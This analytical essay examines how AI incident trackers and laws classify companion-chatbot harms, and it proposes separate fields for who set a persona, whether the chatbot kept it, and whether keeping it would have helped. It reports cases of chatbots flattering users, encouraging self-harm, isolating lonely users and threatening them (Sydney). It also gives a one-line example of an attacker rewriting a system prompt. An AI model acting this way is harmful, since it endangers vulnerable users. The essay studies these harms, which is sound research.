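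Some entries also combine products. *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) includes a story that groups ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika as chatbots linked to deaths. Anyone counting the monitor's entries to compare general assistants with companions would have to check the articles.

The OECD could improve on this, without changing its definition, by showing "use" and "malfunction" as separate fields and requiring a reason for each. It would then have to decide whose intention a malfunction departs from.

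### CSET's six mechanisms

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, comes closest to what a persona label would need. It classifies harms by how they come about instead of by what they are. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied in depth, then checked them on a fresh random sample of 200 from the AI Incident Database. An incident counted as AI harm only if the system's behaviour was directly linked to the harm.

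The table gives her definitions with a chatbot example for each. The examples are illustrations, and Hoffmann did not classify them.

| Mechanism | Intended harm? | What happens | Possible chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | A company trains and sells an anorexia coach |
| AI misuse | Yes | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Someone prompts a general model to act as an anorexia coach |
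| Attack on an AI system | Yes | A cyberattack changes what the system does | An intruder rewrites a companion's system prompt |
| AI failure | No | The system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output | A search assistant declares its love for a user |
| Failure of human oversight | No | People who should catch the problem miss it | Moderators overlook messages that a monitoring system has flagged |
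| Integration harm | No | A working system does harm in the setting where someone puts it | A devoted companion, true to its character, draws a lonely user away from friends |

Persona breakdown fits "AI failure", which Hoffmann describes as behaviour that the developer, the deployer and the user generally did not expect. Her examples include generative systems that threatened users. The category fits less well if a user worked to make the chatbot lose its character, since that user expected the result.

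Hoffmann reserves "harm by design" for systems whose developers want to cause harm, such as weapons, apps that make fake nude images, and shopping sites that allegedly rigged their rankings against competitors. Luka did not build Replika to hurt anyone, and whoever wrote a "possessive boyfriend" character probably wanted to entertain. Persona-design harm would mostly count as integration harm, because the system works as intended and the harm is a side effect. A coder who went by the names alone would put many companion cases under the wrong mechanism.

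Hoffmann's examples of integration harm include a scheduling program at Starbucks that saved the company money but gave its staff unpredictable hours. Like that program, a companion tuned to keep people talking serves one party's goal and neglects another's. But the program's harm came from the setting in which Starbucks used it, whereas a jealous character is a problem wherever someone runs it. A tracker that used CSET's six mechanisms would separate most breakdowns from most design harms, but it would group companions with scheduling tools and gunfire detectors.

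The scheme depends on intent, which outsiders can seldom establish. Hoffmann writes that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between accident and purpose, and that these middle cases make harm by design hard to tell from integration harm. She assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under that rule, the allegations against Character.AI would stay under integration harm until someone produced internal documents, and most of the documents in Garcia's case never became public. This is reasonable for a researcher working from news reports, but companies that keep their files private get the milder label.

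In Hoffmann's sample of 200 incidents, an AI failure contributed to the harm in 89, making it by far the most common mechanism. In another 48, almost a quarter of the sample, she could tell that somebody had meant harm but not whether the developer had built the system for it or a user had misused an ordinary model. Most of the bots in *Incident 975* would present the same difficulty, since an outsider often cannot identify the model behind a character. Hoffmann charted the undecided cases separately from the confirmed ones, which is more informative than forcing a choice.

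She still argues for separating harm by design from misuse, because remedies have to reach the developer in the first case and the user in the second. A similar argument supports separating persona breakdown from persona-design harm. She also lets one incident have several mechanisms, so her scheme could describe a companion chatbot whose warmth keeps a user talking until its safeguards fail.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses to AI incidents, using 9,705 news articles, 6,893 of which described a response. One of its new categories covers corrective and restrictive actions, such as limits on a system or its features. Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing conversations and Character.AI's ban on chats for under-18s would probably both go there, although Microsoft was responding to a breakdown and Character.AI was keeping children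 away from characters that might have been working as written. A record of responses therefore can't replace a record of causes.

### Harm without a date

Trackers record events, but much of the harm that people attribute to companion chatbots does not happen in a single event. Hoffmann excludes "the adverse effects of AI companions on human relationships" from her study, along with effects such as those of AI on education, because they rarely appear as individual incidents. Li and colleagues expect few cumulative harms in their data for the same reason, since both of their sources define an incident as a single event. In an earlier version of their paper, they add that psychological addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking may fall largely on the people who use generative AI. Counting those harms could change their finding that most of the people hurt are not users.

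When a gradual harm does get into the AI Incident Database, its editors have to give it a date. Sewell's entry carries the date of his death. The Texas entry is dated 12 December 2024, the day the editors give for the mother's lawsuit, although she describes her son's decline over about six months. The editors mark the date for the 11-year-old girl as approximate, based on when she started using the app. Paeth and colleagues call such problems temporal ambiguities. Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped accuse families wrongly of fraud. Nobody can say exactly when that harm began, or when it ended for parents whose children went into foster care.

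The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The editors also accept long-running problems and harms to whole groups, which Paeth and colleagues describe as the hardest to analyse and compare. A companion case can therefore be included without a death, as Replika's was, provided that journalists write about it.

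Trackers probably have the same bias towards breakdowns as collections of users' complaints, because they count only harms that become news. A companion that agrees every evening that its user needs no other friends may never produce an event that a journalist can report. Trackers can also miss breakdowns, since an assistant can drift gradually over months of conversation. Even perfect mechanism labels would not add the harms that were never reported.

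### What the law calls a companion

New York and California both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, but the laws define the term differently.

New York's law covers AI systems *designed* to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. California's SB 243 covers any system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, as well as some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

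Replika clearly falls under both definitions. ChatGPT arguably meets California's, since the chat logs of Moore and colleagues show that it can remember a user and sustain something like a relationship. In New York, OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship. California's wording would be more likely to cover an assistant that drifted into the role of a partner, because the developer's intent does not matter there. Neither definition depends on whether a chatbot kept its persona.

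Both laws require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the user is talking to a machine. California also requires annual reports to its Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. Operators must state how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures, but they do not have to describe individual incidents. A high number of referrals could mean that many users were in distress or that the chatbot was good at noticing distress. Like OpenAI's count of referrals in the Raine case, the total would not show what the chatbot said between referrals.

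The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. "Malfunctioning" describes a breakdown, and "incident" is broad enough to include a system that worked as designed. As with the OECD's definition, the person reporting does not have to say which of these happened.

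The Act's duties depend more on the type of system than on the type of failure. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone has died. The Act does not list companionship itself as a high-risk use, so the maker of a small companion app may have no duty to report. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. A death linked to a general assistant could therefore be reported to the authorities while a similar death linked to a companion app was not.

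When a provider of a high-risk system reports an incident, the provider must also investigate it and take corrective action. For a chatbot, it would have to find out whether the replies departed from the design, using the prompts, logs and model versions that public trackers lack. Those findings go to the authorities, and the Act does not require anyone to add them to a public database.

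## Coding the two separately: a trial on six cases

An incident tracker has three ways to record how a chatbot's character contributed to a harm. The simplest is to put every such harm in one category. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which classified 202 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, has such a category, covering both systems that depart from their intended function and systems that disappoint people "even when operating as designed". In its separate classification of causes, the paper attributes ten incidents to questionable functions that developers had built in.

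A tracker could instead make the coder choose either breakdown or design for each incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule to code 1,331 reported incidents involving children, assigning each incident only one failure mode from a longer list.

The remaining option is to use separate fields, in which the coder answers three questions:

- *Who set the persona?* The answer can name the model's developer, the company that runs the product, the character's author, the user, or several of these. The coder also notes whose intention the other two answers refer to.
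- *Did the chatbot keep it?* Yes, partly, no or unknown.
- *Would keeping it have prevented the harm?* Yes, no or unknown.

These fields are new and untested, and no tracker uses them, but they draw on older precedents. Asking whether the persona held follows ISO's separation of malfunctions from intended functions. "Unknown" follows medical device regulators, who have a code for causes that investigators could not establish. Asking who set the persona follows CSET, which separates design from misuse because remedies have to reach different people. The last question is the persona test.

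*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Its main coder, a language model, had to give a supporting quotation and an explanation for every label, which is a practice worth copying.

If the chatbot kept its persona, the coder must enter "no" in the last field, whether keeping it would have helped, because the harm happened anyway. That field adds information only when the chatbot departed from its persona at least partly. For example, a companion's card might tell it to discourage friendships. One evening it starts to write nonsense, but by then its user has stopped seeing anyone. The coder would enter "no" for whether it kept the persona and "no" for whether keeping it would have helped. If coders had to choose between the two categories, a hurried one might see the nonsense and choose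 "breakdown".

### Six cases under each scheme

The table applies all three schemes to six cases. A dagger (†) marks an answer on which two careful coders could reasonably differ. The daggers are judgements based on the public record, because nobody has asked two coders to label these cases.

| Case | Single category | Rival categories | Whose persona | Kept? | Would keeping it have prevented the harm? |
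|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's Daenerys character (Garcia) | Character harm | Design | Unidentified author and Character.AI † | Yes | No |
| Replika's advances on users who wanted a friend | Character harm | Breakdown † | The user † | No | Yes |
| Replika's removal of erotic role-play | Character harm † | Design † | The user † | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT (Raine) | Character harm | Breakdown † | OpenAI | Partly † | Unknown † |
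| The withdrawn GPT-4o update | Character harm | Breakdown † | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Bing's "Sydney" | Character harm † | Breakdown | Microsoft | No † | Yes |

**Garcia.** In the messages that Garcia quoted, the character stayed a devoted lover throughout, so it kept its persona. It is less clear who set that persona. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that Garcia's complaint blamed the company, whereas the company's motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible. The dispute affects who should act but not the label "design". The answer for the company would change if Character.AI already required characters to drop their roles when a user mentioned suicide.

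Jiao and colleagues coded this case as "Overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". That label covers both something the user did and something the company did, so a reader cannot tell which the coder meant. The researchers noted two contributing failures, the lack of any referral to crisis help and an intimate style of conversation that a minor could access, but their counts include neither because each incident has only one code.

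**Replika's advances.** The advances departed from the user's intention, but it is uncertain whether they departed from Luka's, because Luka sold erotic role-play. A coder who must choose between the two categories has to discard one of these findings. With separate fields, the coder can fill in the last two answers once for the user's intention and again for Luka's.

**The removal of erotic role-play.** The two intentions lead to opposite answers here. Luka's new rule worked as planned, but users who had set up a romantic partner lost that partner. The harm is their grief, which keeping the old persona would have prevented. Some coders might leave the case out because companies often withdraw features, but the mourning in the forum posts that De Freitas and colleagues collected is a reason to include it.

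**Raine.** OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to help, and his parents say that it also steered him away from help, so "partly" fits both accounts. A coder who gave no weight to untested allegations would enter "unknown". The last answer is "unknown" in any case, because it depends on how Adam would have responded to different replies, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. If coders had to choose one category, one could choose "breakdown" because OpenAI has said that safeguards may degrade in long conversations, and another could choose "design" because OpenAI built in memory and warmth on purpose.

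**The GPT-4o update.** The updated model departed from OpenAI's published specification. Keeping the intended character would have prevented whatever harm the flattery caused, though the public record contains more examples of bad replies than of injuries. A coder could still argue for "design" because OpenAI chose the training signal that weakened the model's restraint. The three fields record that the model left its character but not why, so recording the reason would require another field.

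Coding this case also requires knowing the exact model version. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises existing databases for leaving out details such as version numbers. If an entry named only "ChatGPT", readers could not tell whether it meant the update or the earlier GPT-4o that Adam Raine used.

**Sydney.** The chatbot left its role as a search assistant, but some coders would enter "partly" because the name Sydney came from Microsoft's own prompt. Others would question whether an unsettling conversation counts as harm, a problem that arises equally under every coding scheme.

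All six cases get the same label under the single category. Under the rival categories, two answers are firm and four are doubtful. With separate fields, six of the eighteen answers are doubtful, and three of them concern whose intention counts. Readers can see what the coders disagreed about and re-sort the cases by the intention they care about, though the separate fields do not settle these disputes.

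### What a single count hides

Suppose a tracker records 100 incidents in a year, 40 of them breakdowns and 60 design harms (the numbers are invented). Developers then find a way to keep long conversations stable, which halves the number of breakdowns.

| | Before the fix | After the fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns | 40 | 20 | −50% |
| Design harms | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| All incidents | 100 | 80 | −20% |

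A tracker with a single category would show only the last row. A regulator who read it might conclude that the fix had helped somewhat everywhere and require it of companion apps, where it would do nothing. The separate rows show that the fix halved the breakdowns and that design harms, now three quarters of the total, need a different remedy. If companion apps had also gained users that year and design harms had risen to 80, the total would have stayed at 100 and the fix would have looked useless.

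A raw count also depends on how often people report incidents, how many people use the systems and how often use leads to harm, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They tried to separate these factors for US conversations about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users raised the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. Bad responses therefore rose in number but fell from about 60% of these conversations to about a third.

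Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT held for every chatbot, including Character.AI and Replika. If the improvement came from better general assistants, the pooled rate could hide a lack of improvement in companions. The researchers acknowledge that their method can hide such differences and suggest analyzing character platforms separately. Unlike a persona field, that would separate products rather than mechanisms. Most harm from an assistant with no assigned role may come from breakdown, and most harm on a character platform from design, but product and mechanism don't always match. In the Stanford-led logs, one user pasted a lover's description into a general assistant.

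### Missing evidence about the intended character

The most practical objection to separate fields is that coders who work from news stories would seldom know how to fill them in. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs and system details among the things that public databases lack. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds the same problem in media reports. AI companies seldom fill the gap. They reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match with filings from before and after the event.

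If coders lack this evidence, they may guess. The counts that Jiao and colleagues give for their four groups of failure modes add up to 1,331, so they assigned every incident a failure mode and left none as unknown. They had included only incidents with enough detail to code, but 112 of those still lacked the information needed to say how an individual child had been harmed. The cause was probably unclear in at least some of those 112.

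The guesses may also follow a pattern. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), which introduced the AI Incident Database's GMF taxonomy, suggests that coders look at earlier labelled incidents when a report contains little technical detail. Coders who did this for personas would label the next Character.AI case a design harm because the last one was labelled that way. A researcher who later counted the labels would seem to find strong evidence that Character.AI's harms come from design, but much of it would only reflect the coders' assumption.

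This objection is strong against rival categories, which don't let a coder record that something is unknown, but weaker against separate fields, which do. An "unknown" entry is information about the evidence. If 70% of companion entries were marked "unknown", readers would learn how little companies disclose and would see that the other 30% were not a complete picture. Mengesha and colleagues likewise treat "unclassifiable" as a valid result that shows where data is missing.

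The fields also differ in how much evidence they need. According to the paper on the GMF taxonomy, coders should be able to identify a system's purpose from the incident report alone, with little speculation. It is harder to establish whether the system kept a particular character. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), three coders reached 93% agreement on what people did to repair the harm after an incident, which is the kind of fact that reporters write down.

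Causes can be coded reliably if the coders have inside information. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 failures in a working AI service by root cause. When engineers relabelled 31 of them using a written rulebook, Cohen's kappa was 0.89. The sample was small, and "infrastructure failure" is easier to recognise than a lapse in character, but the result suggests that low agreement on causes is partly due to coders lacking inside information.

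Some of the missing evidence comes out later. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the AlienChat case, in which a Shanghai court convicted two app developers in September 2025 of producing obscene material for profit. Their chatbot ran on another company's model, and the court treated their changes to the system prompt as evidence that they intended the sexual conversations. When the app first made news, a coder might have entered "unknown" for whether the chatbot kept its persona, but could now enter "yes".

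*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a similar approach in the European Commission's reporting scheme, which asks for a likely cause at first and the definitive one in a final report. A public tracker would need someone to return to old entries, which is a real weakness. *From Incidents to Insights* recounts a conversation with a volunteer who submits many of the AI Incident Database's reports. The volunteer stops looking for more on an incident when new articles add nothing or time runs out, so a court filing that appears two years later could easily go unnoticed.

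### Companies that promise little

Separate coding could also reward the wrong companies. If a developer publishes a detailed specification, coders will record every lapse from it as a breakdown. A companion app company that promises only "a friend who is always there" can hardly break its promise. If readers ranked companies by breakdowns, the careful developer would look worse than the careless one, and companies would learn to publish less detailed specifications.

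The objection is right that a company can lower its breakdown count by promising little. But the incident stays on the record, because the entry records that the persona held, that keeping it would not have prevented the harm, and who set it. The incident then counts as a design harm, which is at least as serious a finding as a breakdown. Publishing breakdowns alone would create a bad incentive, so a tracker should always give both figures.

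A published specification does not make the judgement easy. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people labelled whether each of a set of model replies complied with a statement from a published behaviour specification, and their kappa scores were low. The paper attributes this to one label dominating, because most replies complied. Coders of chatbot incidents would have the same difficulty on a companion platform if nearly every character kept its persona.

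Coders may find it harder to say who set a persona than who built the model. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, two language models coded the same sample in three runs. Their kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 on which company had provided the system and 0.66 to 0.84 on which organisation had deployed it. The study used the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone who uses an AI system privately, so a teenager who writes a character card at home would not appear in the record. A persona field would therefore need its own list of roles, including "character's author" and "user".

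### Breakdown as an excuse

Lawyers and journalists quote incident databases, and "breakdown" sounds like bad luck. The coder would mean only that the chatbot left its character, but a company could cite the entry as independent confirmation that nobody was to blame, even if its engineers had predicted the failure. Victims' lawyers usually blame the design, so a neutral database could end up supporting the defendant's account.

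Separate fields reduce this risk because no entry has to contain the word. "Persona kept: no" records what the chatbot did without assigning fault. The persona test already seemed to need a field for earlier warnings, and that field would hold the evidence bearing on fault, provided it were limited to dated public evidence, such as a complaint, a test result or a company's own statement. For Raine, it could list OpenAI's admission about long conversations, with a date showing that it came after Adam's death, so that readers would not take it as proof of what the company had known before.

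The objection is still partly right. Many warnings never become public, and an empty field may make a company look blameless. Li and colleagues suggest that design and development failures are probably under-reported too, because companies have little incentive to disclose problems they find in their own testing. A tracker should therefore have separate entries for "no warning found" and "nobody has looked".

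### The same harm under two labels

The mechanism may not matter to the person harmed. A teenager who comes to believe that only a chatbot understands her is just as alone whether an assistant drifted into that role or a companion was designed for it. Her parents, her doctor and a crisis service need to know what happened to her. Dividing such cases between two labels could also make them harder to find and make each group look too small to matter. Mengesha and colleagues had good reason to pool assistants and companions, because they were asking how often chatbots fail people who talk about suicide.

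This is a good argument for using the same harm label in both cases, which separate fields allow. A tracker would enter "psychological harm" or "death" as it does now, and anyone could still count every death. The persona fields would matter to the people who have to prevent the next case. Jiao and colleagues group their failure modes partly by who can act on them, with model faults left to the developer and misleading social design addressed through the product and the rules around it. They concluded from the Garcia case that a long relationship can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a rule, so checking replies one at a time would not have caught the problem. They suggest evaluating whole sessions.

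Filling in each field takes time, and a volunteer who spends twenty minutes on a persona could have entered another incident instead. A tracker could reduce this work by opening the fields only when a chatbot's character is part of the reported harm. Most entries, such as those on deepfakes or faulty cameras, would not need them.

### Rare categories and disagreement between coders

Even well-informed coders would sometimes disagree. Jiao and colleagues had two people code 150 incidents independently and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones from 0.67, and the team calls all its findings on failure modes provisional. Agreement was lowest where the categories inherently overlap, as improper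 and malicious use do, and breakdown and design overlap in much the same way.

Moderate agreement can still support a useful count if both categories are common. If two coders each put one record in ten in the wrong category, at random, and 40 of 100 incidents were true breakdowns, their kappa would be about 0.63, slightly below the alpha for failure modes. On average, a coder would label 42 incidents as breakdowns before the fix (36 correctly and 6 by mistake) and 24 after it. Breakdowns would seem to fall by 43% instead of 50%, and design harms by 3% instead of 0%, so the counts would still show which category the fix reduced.

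If only 5 of the 100 incidents were true breakdowns, the same coders would label 14 as breakdowns, and more than 9 of those would be design harms. Their kappa would be only about 0.25, although they were as careful as before. If a fix then halved the true number, they would still label about 12, so a tracker could not tell from these counts whether the fix had worked.

Published studies show the same effect. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which covers 185 reports, agreement on whether a case involved harm to others was 93.5%, but kappa was only 0.27. Self-harm reached 99.5% and 0.92. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) found kappa scores as low as zero when one of its annotators gave every item the same label. It therefore also reports raw agreement and a measure called Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, with π as the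 average share of records that the coders gave one of them, the formula is

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

AC1 can mislead in the opposite direction. In the earlier invented example, two coders each found five breakdowns among 50 records but had none in common, which gave a kappa of −0.11. There π is 0.1, so chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / 0.82, or about 0.76, which looks respectable even though the coders did not agree on a single breakdown. A tracker should also publish the share of records that both coders called a breakdown among those that either did, which is simpler and in this example is zero.

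Trackers can report disagreement between coders. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models classify 6,639 incidents and put those they disagreed on in a separate tier. Its results were less reliable for news-style accounts of harm, which is how most companion cases reach a database. Automated coding does not avoid disagreement. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five security incidents, and their labels had an average overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT's overlap with human coders was about 0.55. Allmendinger and colleagues had much better results with a newer model, a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents, but none of their labels required the coder to judge a chatbot's character.

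More careful coding cannot make up for a shortage of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Three of the twelve were broad stories, such as OpenAI's figures on suicidal users, and two of these alone raised the estimated number of harms into the tens of thousands. Only 15 of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* involved Character.AI. With so few cases, persona fields could help a reader find and compare similar ones, but a yearly percentage of breakdowns would mean little.
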